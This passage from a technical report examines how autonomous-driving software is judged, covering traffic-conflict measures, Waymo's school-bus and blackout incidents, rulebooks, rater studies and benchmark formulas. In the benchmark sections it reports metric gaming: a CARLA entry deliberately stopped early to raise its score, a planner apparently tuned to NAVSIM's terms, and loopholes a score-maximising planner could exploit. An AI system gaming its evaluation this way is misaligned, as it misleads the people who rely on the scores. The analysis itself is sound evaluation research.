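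Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such estimates with police records of crashes at five junctions in Leeds from 2021 to 2023. They simulated one hour of traffic at each junction five times, using two driver models. One followed simple rules, and the other was a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic.

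When the team analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions made with the learned drivers fell within the 95% interval for the true crash rate. When they pooled the five hours, three of the five did. The predictions made with the rule-based drivers were zero or invalid, and none fell within the interval. The team suspects this is because, unlike earlier and more successful studies, they did not adjust the rule-based drivers to the junctions.

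The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the junctions had only one to eight crashes each in three years, so the intervals are wide and all overlap. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also fall within all five intervals, and a guess of one a year would have a smaller average error than either set of predictions from the learned drivers. These guesses benefit from hindsight, and the learned drivers did correctly identify the junction with the most crashes. But for one junction with an actual rate of one crash a year, the two ways of analysing the same simulations gave 1.79 and 0.01. The method may also be flawed, because the formula that Liu, Prato and Markkula print for the yearly total does not include the number of conflicts. If their calculation left it out too, some of the agreement between predicted and actual crash rates is luck.

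Counting the simulated crashes directly worked much worse. It gave an estimate of 47,304 crashes a year for one junction, where the real figure was fewer than three, and zero for three others. The rule-based drivers never crashed into each other. Simulated crashes can therefore be a poor guide to real ones, even when the simulated near misses look realistic. The built-in drivers in Highway-env also follow simple rules, so near misses recorded there may not be a good guide to real roads either.

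### Thresholds and excessive gaps

Researchers disagree about the cut-off for PET, just as KoMA and LimSim++ differ on TTC. Salah and colleagues cite a PET threshold of up to 6 seconds for identifying conflicts, while Liu, Wang and colleagues class a PET of 5 seconds or more as ultra-conservative. A car that enters a crossing 5.5 seconds after a pedestrian has left it could therefore be in a conflict under the first threshold and ultra-conservative under the second.

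Extreme value theory can make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) describes this as one of the theory's main benefits, because the data determine the threshold. But researchers still have to read the threshold off a set of plots, and it varies with the data. For the learned drivers in Leeds, the thresholds ranged from 0.8 to 2 seconds. The common value of 1.5 seconds is in the middle of that range but would have been wrong for some of the junctions.

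Any threshold also creates an incentive to barely meet it. A driver that keeps its TTC at 1.6 seconds always passes a 1.5-second test, although it has almost no time to react. Measures without a threshold always reward a larger margin, so the easiest way to improve the score is to leave a very large gap.

While cruising behind another vehicle, Autoware kept a gap of 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5, compared with a normal range of 0.9 to 2.2. At the median gap, a lane could carry only about 420 vehicles an hour, compared with up to 2,400 at gaps of 1.5 seconds. If a developer stored only the experiences with the largest margins, these runs would be among the first to enter the memory, though Liu, Wang and colleagues do not suggest that Autoware was designed to do well on such measures.

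The five categories avoid this by also treating too much distance as a departure from normal driving. A developer could accept only pairs from the normal range, with different limits for following, merging and crossing. That would exclude both the tailgating car and the one that hangs back for no reason, but it could also leave the memory without examples. For example, none of Autoware's 120 following runs contained any normal cruising, although all of them ended without a collision.

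## Judging conduct when nothing was hit

Safety margins measure how close a car came to others, but some driving is unacceptable at any distance. On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta had stopped to let students off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A Waymo robotaxi with no safety driver approached from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and continued down the road along the bus's other side, past the stop arm. It hit nobody, so under the no-accident rule its decisions could have entered an experience memory as examples to follow.

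The alternative is to judge whether the driver obeyed the law, gave way, signalled and left others room, regardless of whether an accident followed. Someone has to define good conduct in a form that a person or a program can check.

### School buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about the Atlanta bus. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no crashes or injuries. The investigators still thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

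Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another 6. In one Austin case, the robotaxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter that The Robot Report describes.

Waymo's recall filing of 10 December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the cause. The software had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12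 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it had already installed an update so that the cars no longer put keeping out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its software fix. The inquiry is not a finding of fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

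One of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause, but the new order of priorities could hardly have helped, because the car was acting on wrong information about the bus.

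Eleven days later, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Under the no-accident rule, the drive in Austin would pass and the one in Santa Monica would fail. But whether the Santa Monica car drove badly depends on its conduct, such as its speed near the school and how soon it braked, so the collision alone does not settle the question.

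Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A fleet's accident rate can be low even if its cars behave badly in a rare situation, because the rate covers all their driving.

The regulator's routine data would not have revealed the problem either, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not illegal passes that end without one. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). For the illegal passes, investigators instead had news reports, citations and footage from cameras on the buses.

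### Blocked streets and emergency crews

A robotaxi can also cause harm by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so the figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car manually. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

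Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes waited for a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo then began giving its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

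Other incidents followed the same pattern. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. A separate Waymo recall in 2026 concerned software that could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA reported that Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had a remedy.

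### Turning traffic law into a test

A program can check conduct most directly if someone translates traffic law into measurable conditions. While a stopped school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out, a simulator could record how far the car travels past the point where it must stop. Any distance above zero is a violation. The program also needs to include exceptions, such as the rule in many US states that lets oncoming traffic continue if a median divides the road.

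Some violations come in degrees. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, give a way to score speeding that depends on both its size and its duration. For a drive of length $T$ with speed $v(t)$ and speed limit $v_{\max}$, the score is

$$\text{violation}=\sqrt{\int_0^T \max\bigl(0,\;v(t)-v_{\max}\bigr)^2\,dt}$$

A car that exceeds the speed limit by 2 metres per second for nine seconds scores 6, the same as a car that exceeds it by 6 metres per second for one second.

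Writing such conditions by hand for a whole traffic code takes a great deal of work. Three earlier test sets that Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, compare with their own contain only 24 to 54 rules each. Their system, DriveReg, looks up the relevant law in each situation instead:

1. A model that can interpret images describes the scene from the car's cameras and writes a search query.
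2. A search program finds the most similar paragraphs in a collection of statutes, city regulations, driving manuals and court cases, then picks out the most relevant sentences.
3. A language model, such as GPT-4o, checks every candidate action against those sentences. An action is compliant if it breaks no binding rule, and safe if it also follows the non-binding guidelines.
4. DriveReg keeps only the actions that pass both checks.

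The team tested DriveReg on 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, which they annotated using 562 rules. Of the scenarios, 360 are written descriptions and 140 come from real drives. The hard written scenarios involve local peculiarities or at least three rules at once, such as a school bus at a junction with broken signals. In these, DriveReg judged compliance correctly for 99% of actions and safety for 94%. In the normal written scenarios, both figures were 98%.

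These are strong results, but they mainly test whether the model can apply the law to facts that someone has already written down. In the Austin case of January 2026, the law was clear and the mistake was about the facts. A legal checker given the assistant's answer would have approved the pass. Selecting single sentences is also risky, because a statute may put a rule in one sentence and its exception in another. DriveReg's list of possible actions includes slowing down but not staying stopped, which is what drivers must do for a stopped school bus.

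Another difficulty arises when every available action breaks some rule. DriveReg then has nothing left to recommend.

### Ranking the rules

Suppose a delivery van blocks part of the lane. The car can squeeze past it, cross the lane line to leave more room, or wait. To choose, a driver has to know which rules matter most. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Helou and colleagues, most of them at the autonomous driving company Motional, tested one with 14 rules, including these:

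| Rule, from higher to lower priority | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Do not hit pedestrians or other vulnerable road users | Any such collision |
| Do not hit vehicles | Any such collision |
| Acknowledge people in the car's path | Failing to slow down enough to show that the car will leave them room |
| Yield to vehicles | Forcing a vehicle with right of way to change course, even without a near miss |
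| Drive on the correct side of the road | Driving against the direction of traffic |
| Keep clear of vehicles to the side | Passing too close |
| Stay in lane | Crossing a lane line, even legally |

The method compares two drives by the most important rule that each one violates. The drive that violates the less important of these rules ranks higher. If the rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller violation score ranks higher. The experts who wrote the rulebook left a few pairs of rules unranked, such as clearance on the left and on the right, so the method can't rank some pairs of drives.

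Under the yielding rule, a careless driver commits a violation even if another driver prevents the crash by braking or swerving.

Moving into the next lane to pass the delivery van ranks higher than squeezing past it, because changing lanes violates only the lane rule, while squeezing past violates the clearance rule. Many traffic codes likewise let a driver cross a line to pass an obstruction when the way is clear.

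The ranking works less well if the next lane is for oncoming traffic. Crossing the line then breaks the rule about staying on the correct side of the road, which outranks clearance, so squeezing past ranks higher under the rulebook even if the oncoming lane is empty. Helou and colleagues showed 14 people two videos of a similar choice. In the first, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while in the second it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 preferred the second. The team suggests that a less strict rulebook could ignore small violations of an important rule, with the threshold learned from data.

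None of the 14 rules requires progress, so a car that waits behind the van forever violates nothing and ranks above both ways of passing. A developer who used this rulebook to select memories would fill them with timid choices. A rule requiring progress could correct this if it ranked above staying in lane but below avoiding collisions and keeping clearance.

Waymo's school-bus recall involved this kind of priority. Staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, but the software sometimes put the wrong one first. Such mistakes become more likely as the number of rules grows, because someone has to decide for each pair which rule comes first, if either does. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and the 562 rules in the DriveReg dataset would form 157,641.

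### Asking people which drive is better

Developers can also learn what counts as good conduct from human judgements. The Reasonable Crowd is a collection of such judgements about 92 simulated scenarios. Raters watched two videos of a car driving through the same scene in different ways and picked the more reasonable one. The 65 raters, who all reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs of videos, about 24 for each pair.

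Raters often disagreed. If $n_1$ people prefer the first drive and $n_2$ the second, the agreement between them is

$$a=\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{n_1+n_2}$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. In 45% of the pairs, agreement was above 0.8, which means that more than nine in ten raters chose the same drive. In 11% it was 0.2 or less, a split of 60 to 40 or closer.

Helou and colleagues combined all the judgements into an overall ranking and measured how often each method agreed with it. The rulebook, whose writers had never seen the ratings, agreed on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the ratings, agreed 82.3% of the time. The median rater agreed 84.1% of the time, so neither method was far behind a typical person.

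The random forest was right in 93% of the pairs on which raters agreed most, but only 61% of those on which they agreed least. Disagreement between raters is a smaller problem for an acceptance rule than it first appears, because a developer could reject a choice only when nearly everyone prefers an alternative, and accept either choice when raters are split.

Raters can also point out rules that need adjusting. In one drive of a pair, the car changed lanes to leave extra room for a pedestrian who was not on the road. All 14 raters preferred the other drive, where it stayed closer. This suggests that the rulebook's required distance was too large.

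But majorities are an unreliable guide to serious harm. One pair of videos compared hitting a vehicle with hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and 5 of 34 raters preferred the second. Some may have misunderstood the videos, which did not always show clearly whether there had been a collision. Two models trained on the ratings, including the random forest, also ranked the second higher. The rulebook cannot produce that ranking because its first rule outranks all the others. It therefore makes sense to set the most important priorities by hand and use ratings for finer questions of spacing and courtesy.

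### The careful and competent driver

British law judges human drivers against what a careful and competent driver would do. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this standard to self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to publish safety principles that will ensure authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains.

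*Automated vehicles* (2026) opened the department's consultation on a draft statement of safety principles in June 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft contains ten principles and that the consultation closed on 9 September. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists the five areas of behaviour from which the department derived the principles: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Officials will use the principles to decide which vehicles to authorise and to evaluate fleets each year. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

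The British standard of a careful and competent driver is more demanding than a comparison with the average driver, because an offence counts even if many drivers commit it. When the robotaxi passed the school bus in Austin in January, five other vehicles did too, so a comparison with ordinary drivers might have excused it. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

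However, two assessors can disagree about what such a driver would have done. The United States is taking a different approach. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which US law requires to be objective, with tests that let manufacturers check their own vehicles. Objective tests suit a rule such as staying stopped for a school bus, but they are harder to write for leaving a cyclist enough room on a narrow, icy street. A general standard, by contrast, can cover situations that nobody foresaw.

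### When to judge results and when to judge behaviour

Employers face a similar choice. Agency theory, a branch of economics and management research, studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on its behalf. The principal can reward results, as with a sales commission (*outcome-based control*), or specify what the agent should do and check whether the agent does it (*behaviour-based control*).

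According to Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 review of agency theory, outcome-based control suits tasks whose results are easy to measure, especially if the principal cannot observe the agent's behaviour or does not know what the right behaviour would be. Behaviour-based control suits tasks in which the principal can specify and observe good behaviour, and in which results depend heavily on luck. Part of her argument is that human agents dislike having their pay depend on luck. That reason does not apply to a driving program, but luck also makes outcomes a poor guide to which choices the program should store.

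School buses are a clear case for behaviour-based control. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 stopped buses and illegally passes 500 of them, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures someone. The expected number of injuries is 0.05, so the no-accident rule would probably accept all 500 illegal passes, which would make up 5% of the stored choices. Now suppose a mediocre conduct check catches 80% of the illegal passes and wrongly rejects 1% of the proper stops. It would accept 9,505 choices, of which 100, or about 1.1%, would be illegal passes.

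No statute specifies the right gap or the right moment to accelerate when merging onto a busy motorway. A strict behavioural rule might reject a good manoeuvre that its writers had not thought of. If a developer can repeat the merge many times in varied traffic and count both collisions and delays, the results may be a better guide than any description of good merging.

Behaviour is harder to observe on public roads than in a simulator, and school bus cameras matter because they make one kind of behaviour visible. The remaining difficulty is defining good behaviour.

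### Where conduct rules fall short

Traffic laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and "safe", which a program cannot measure directly. Developers can define some of them with formulas, as RSS does for following distance. Court decisions show how judges have applied these words, which is why DriveReg's sources for Boston include twelve state court cases. For an experience memory, it may be enough to reject clear violations and leave doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

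A more awkward objection is that people like some illegal driving. Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction looks empty, and a car that always stops completely may annoy its passengers and the driver behind. The Reasonable Crowd has no scenarios with stop signs, so it cannot show how much people approve of rolling through them. But its raters unanimously preferred briefly moving onto the wrong side of the road to passing dangerously close.

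Moving over to give another vehicle more room is a better action to store than a rolling stop, which saves a second or two but leaves the driver less time to notice a cyclist. The difference matters more when an agent copies stored actions, because it may retrieve a rolling stop from an empty junction and repeat it at one that only looks empty.

A car can obey the rules on lanes and speed and still be unsafe, for example by following another vehicle at eight metres on a motorway. Developers therefore need to check safety margins as well as legal compliance. They also need rules about obstructing others, because a car waiting at an unlit traffic light may block an ambulance without breaking any other rule.

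Some harm comes from many cars doing the same thing at once. A robotaxi that pauses for a few seconds to ask remote staff whether a junction is clear is being cautious. When hundreds did so during the San Francisco blackout, their requests overwhelmed the staff, and the pauses grew long enough to block streets. Checking one car's choice in one scenario cannot detect this problem, so a developer would have to simulate a whole fleet and the staff who answer its requests.

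## Combining safety, progress and comfort in one score

Helou and colleagues' rulebook has no rule that requires progress. If a public benchmark for driving software didn't require it either, a team could win with a car that never moves. Benchmark organisers therefore combine safety with progress, and often comfort, in a single score. LimSim++ uses such a score to select what enters an experience memory.

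### Three formulas

The CARLA leaderboard's driving score starts from $R$, the percentage of the route completed, so a motionless car gets zero. Penalties then reduce the score. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies $R$ by a factor $p_j$ for each infraction of type $j$, where $n_j$ is the number of such infractions:

$$\text{score}_{2.0}=R\times\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

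The current version, which CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* describes, adds the penalties up first:

$$\text{score}_{2.1}=\frac{R}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor $p$ (2.0) | Coefficient $c$ (2.1) | Score for finishing after one (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 63 |
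| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 |

A single infraction lowers the score by about the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions now lower it much less than before. A drive completed with five vehicle collisions used to score 7.8 points and now scores 22.2. Both versions also penalise driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. Neither includes comfort or the distance to other vehicles.

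nuPlan, a benchmark from Motional, places a planner in short scenes from recorded drives. Its score multiplies several pass-or-fail terms by a weighted average:

$$\text{nuPlan}=N\,A\,D\,M\times\frac{5T+5P+4S+2C}{16}$$

The manual, Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, defines the terms. $N$ is zero after an at-fault collision with a person or vehicle. $A$ is zero if the car leaves the drivable area by more than 0.3 metres, and $D$ drops to a half or zero if it drives against the traffic. $M$ is zero unless the car covers more than 20% of the human driver's distance, which penalizes a motionless car. In the average, $T$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds, $P$ is the share of the human's distance that the car covers, $S$ reflects the speed limit, and $C$ is 1 if braking, acceleration and turning stay within set limits. If the human also stood still, for instance at a red light, a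 waiting car gets full marks for progress.

Luo and colleagues object that nuPlan's score falls to zero after any at-fault collision, which turns a graded measure back into pass or fail. This slightly overstates the penalty, because one collision with an object such as a traffic cone only halves the score.

NAVSIM scores a path that the software plans for the next four seconds from camera images and other sensor data. The car follows that path to the end without replanning, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the terms of the first version:

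$$\text{NAVSIM}_1=N\,A\times\frac{5P+5T+2C}{12}$$

Progress here is relative to what a strong rule-based planner could safely achieve, and the limit for time to collision is 0.9 seconds. There is no minimum-progress term. The second version, as *Vault* (2026) sets it out, adds pass-or-fail terms for driving direction ($D$) and traffic lights ($L$), a term for lane keeping ($K$), and two comfort terms ($H$ and $E$) in place of one:

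$$\text{NAVSIM}_2=N\,A\,D\,L\times\frac{5P+5T+2K+2H+2E}{16}$$

The second version also waives most penalties if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. This protects planners from errors in the data, but it also excuses bad driving when the human drove badly in the same way. Published results come from two versions of the evaluation program, one of which corrects this filter, and *Vault* compares only methods evaluated with the same program version. *FPD-Drive* (2026) notes that the second version of the score also groups scenes and averages their scores differently, so its results are not comparable with those from the first.

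### The same three drives under each formula

Suppose three cars start from a standstill on a road where the human driver drove normally. The first never moves, and nobody hits it. The second covers the full distance within the speed limit, but comes within 0.8 seconds of a collision and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The third drives the full distance smoothly, but bumps into the car ahead at walking pace near the end.

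| | Parked | Brisk, with a near miss | Smooth, with a late bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-accident rule | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| CARLA 2.0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| CARLA 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 59 |
| nuPlan | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| NAVSIM, first version | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 69 | 44 | 0 |

The brisk car ranks first under CARLA and nuPlan, but the parked car beats it under NAVSIM. The smooth car ranks second under CARLA, far ahead of the parked car, but scores zero under the other two. The near miss gets full marks under CARLA because its formula has no term for closeness.

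NAVSIM gives progress and time to collision the same weight, so a parked car loses as many points for not moving as the brisk car loses for its near miss. The brisk car scores lower because it also brakes hard. If it had braked gently, both cars would score 58 in NAVSIM's first version.

A parked car still scores lower on NAVSIM than good planners, which score around 90. The choice of scenes also keeps simple strategies from scoring well. Dauner and colleagues tested a baseline that keeps its speed and direction constant. On unfiltered data it scored 78.7, against 90.9 for the human drivers. They then removed the scenes in which the baseline scored more than 80 and those in which the human drivers scored below 80. On the remaining training scenes, the baseline scored 22.4 and the human drivers scored 94.9, partly because their low-scoring scenes had been removed.

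### Stopping early

CARLA's old formula can reward a car for stopping early. A car that stops at 60% of the route without an infraction scores 60, while one that finishes after hitting two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6², or 36.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* works out the best place to stop. If infractions reduce the score by an average factor $I$ per kilometre on a route of $L$ kilometres, the expected score after a fraction $x$ of the route is

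$$\text{score}(x)=100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

which peaks after $-1/\ln I$ kilometres, however long the route is. The team estimated $I$ at 0.43 for its own driver, which puts the peak at 1.18 kilometres. In practice it set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5.

On long validation routes, the same driver scored 0.96 when it drove on and completed 69% of the distance, but 5.10 when it stopped early and completed 11%. The team used early stopping in the 2024 CARLA Challenge, placed second in one track and first in the other, and reported the scoring flaw in the same paper. No leading entry in its comparison completed more than 18.1% of the routes, so the paper concludes that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not, though some may just have got stuck. The organisers confirm the general pattern, and CARLA Leaderboard states that participants had worked out that finishing the route was not the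 best strategy.

The paper proposed replacing the accumulated penalty with the average penalty per kilometre, so that the score is about $100xI$ and always rises with distance. With this formula, the drivers that stopped early scored much lower than those that drove on. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses it for long routes and keeps the official score for short ones, where stopping early gains less. Routes in Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, are about 150 metres long, so the driver above would finish well before its best stopping point.

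In March 2025 the organisers chose a different remedy, the summed penalties of version 2.1, and announced that early stopping would no longer work. This is true for a driver whose infractions are spread evenly along the route. If the penalties for a full route add up to $k$, the expected score after completing a fraction $x$ of the route is roughly $100x/(1+kx)$, which rises all the way to the end. In the earlier example of a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre for ten kilometres, finishing now earns 12.5 points and stopping after two kilometres earns 8.3.

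A driving system that expects a collision may still score higher by stopping. If it has completed 60% of the route without an infraction, stopping there scores 60 under the new formula, while finishing the route scores 59 with one vehicle collision and 42 with two. Stopping before a junction that the software can't handle may be the right decision for a real car, but a car that stops on an empty road to protect its score gets the same 60 points on the leaderboard.

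The formula with a minimum-progress term has a similar weakness. Under nuPlan, a car that drives gently, never comes near anyone and covers 21% of the human's distance scores 75, while the brisk car scores 56. Nobody seems to have published a planner that exploits this, but training a planner to maximise the score could produce one.

### High scores that don't carry over

Gains from tuning a planner to one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive uses reactive traffic and multiplies route completion by penalties. The table shows six of the eight planners.

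| Planner | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Bench2Drive score | Routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

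The two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. By contrast, the usual alternative measure, the distance between a planned path and the human driver's, had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score across seven planners. This is another reason for caution about AgentDriver's strict check.

SafeDrive is the exception. It had the best results of all eight planners on every NAVSIM safety term but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. The names of two of its modules, PwNC and TwDAC, include NAVSIM's abbreviations for the collision and drivable-area terms, which suggests that the designers built SafeDrive around those terms. Wang and colleagues attribute the Bench2Drive result to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data don't support this, because Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and still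 beat it on Bench2Drive. The paper also states that these comparisons use a protocol that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

The results are consistent with overfitting to a benchmark but don't prove it, because the planners may also differ in how well they cope with simulated images or in how their small errors build up over a route. Eight planners are too few to separate these explanations.

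The scoring protocol alone makes a large difference. The same planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 73.9 when slow driving counted separately and 65.9 when it reduced the score.

Wang and colleagues also found that a simpler formula, $N\times A\times P$, predicts the Bench2Drive ranking as well as the full NAVSIM score. Multiplying by progress would have the advantage that a parked car scores zero. But the paper's suggestion that time to collision adds little should be treated cautiously, because Bench2Drive's score also ignores near misses. A formula without time to collision can predict the ranking perfectly and still give full marks to a car that nearly hits someone.

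### Who caused the collision

A yes-or-no collision term penalizes a car equally for ramming another and for being rammed. Most benchmarks therefore count only at-fault collisions, but they define fault differently. In nuPlan and NAVSIM, the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits another road user, or if it has a side collision while not fully in one lane. In NAVSIM, it is also at fault for side collisions at a junction. Under the AETHER rule of Li and colleagues, it is at fault unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind.

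*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule with two conditions: the other vehicle must be in front of the ego vehicle at the moment of impact, and the ego vehicle must be moving towards it. The paper attributes this rule to NAVSIM but leaves out NAVSIM's clause about side contact.

| Collision | nuPlan, NAVSIM | AETHER | Self-play study |
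|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle drives into the car ahead | at fault | at fault | at fault |
| Ego vehicle changes lanes into a car beside it | at fault | at fault | not at fault |
| Another car drifts into the ego vehicle, which keeps its lane on an open road | not at fault | at fault | not at fault |
| Ego vehicle cuts in, and a faster car hits it from behind | not at fault | not at fault | not at fault |
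| Ego vehicle stops for no reason and a car hits it from behind | not at fault | not at fault | not at fault |

The main weakness of such rules, shown in the last two rows, is that they assign fault by the positions and speeds at impact, so a driver who created the danger a few seconds earlier is excused. A court would ask why the car had cut in or stopped.

The choice of rule can also change the result of an experiment. Cornelisse and colleagues trained drivers by self-play, in which copies of the same agent share the simulated road and learn from each other. One version also had to stay close to a model of human driving based on 30 minutes of recordings. They tested both versions in 10,000 nine-second scenes with replayed traffic. Adding the human data reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. But collisions of all kinds fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, because those counted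 as someone else's fault rose from about 0.6% to 1.3%.

The likely reason is that the more humanlike driver was slower. It took 6.4 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 3.8 for the other version, and replayed cars don't brake for a slower vehicle. If so, the at-fault figure is the fairer measure here. If the traffic could react, the same increase would suggest that the car was getting in other drivers' way.

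### How hard the impact was

The second refinement is severity. Researchers often measure it by *delta-v*, the change in a vehicle's velocity at impact, because it predicts injuries well. In the self-play study it is

$$\Delta v_i=\frac{m_j}{m_i+m_j}\,(1+e)\,u$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the masses of the evaluated vehicle and the other road user, $u$ is the speed at which they approach each other along the line between their centres, and $e$ is 0.1, which allows for a slight bounce. The simulator contains no real masses, so the team estimated them from each vehicle's size.

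A combined score could distinguish a parking bump from a serious crash by how much each car's speed changes. If two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 2 metres per second, each changes speed by 1.1 metres per second. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the change is 8.3 metres per second. nuPlan already records the intensity of each at-fault collision but doesn't use it in the score.

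A collision rate does not measure severity, which differed sharply between the two versions in the self-play results. The share of at-fault collisions above 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second), where the team says the risk of serious injury rises substantially, was 23.3% without human data and 2.0% with it. The highest value fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The drop in severity is believable, but the exact shares are doubtful because neither set of percentages fits the number of collisions in the same table (213 and 62). The average of 2.10 metres per second for the version without human data is also too low, since its breakdown implies at least 2.5.

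Delta-v has a more serious limitation when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 10.5 metres per second, but the car's changes by only 0.5, about as much as if it had hit another car at 1 metre per second. The study's definition uses the change for the evaluated vehicle, so it is a reasonable guide to the danger for passengers in that vehicle but badly underestimates the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. A score that includes severity should use the larger of the two values or have a separate rule for people outside vehicles.

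### How much crash risk a formula accepts

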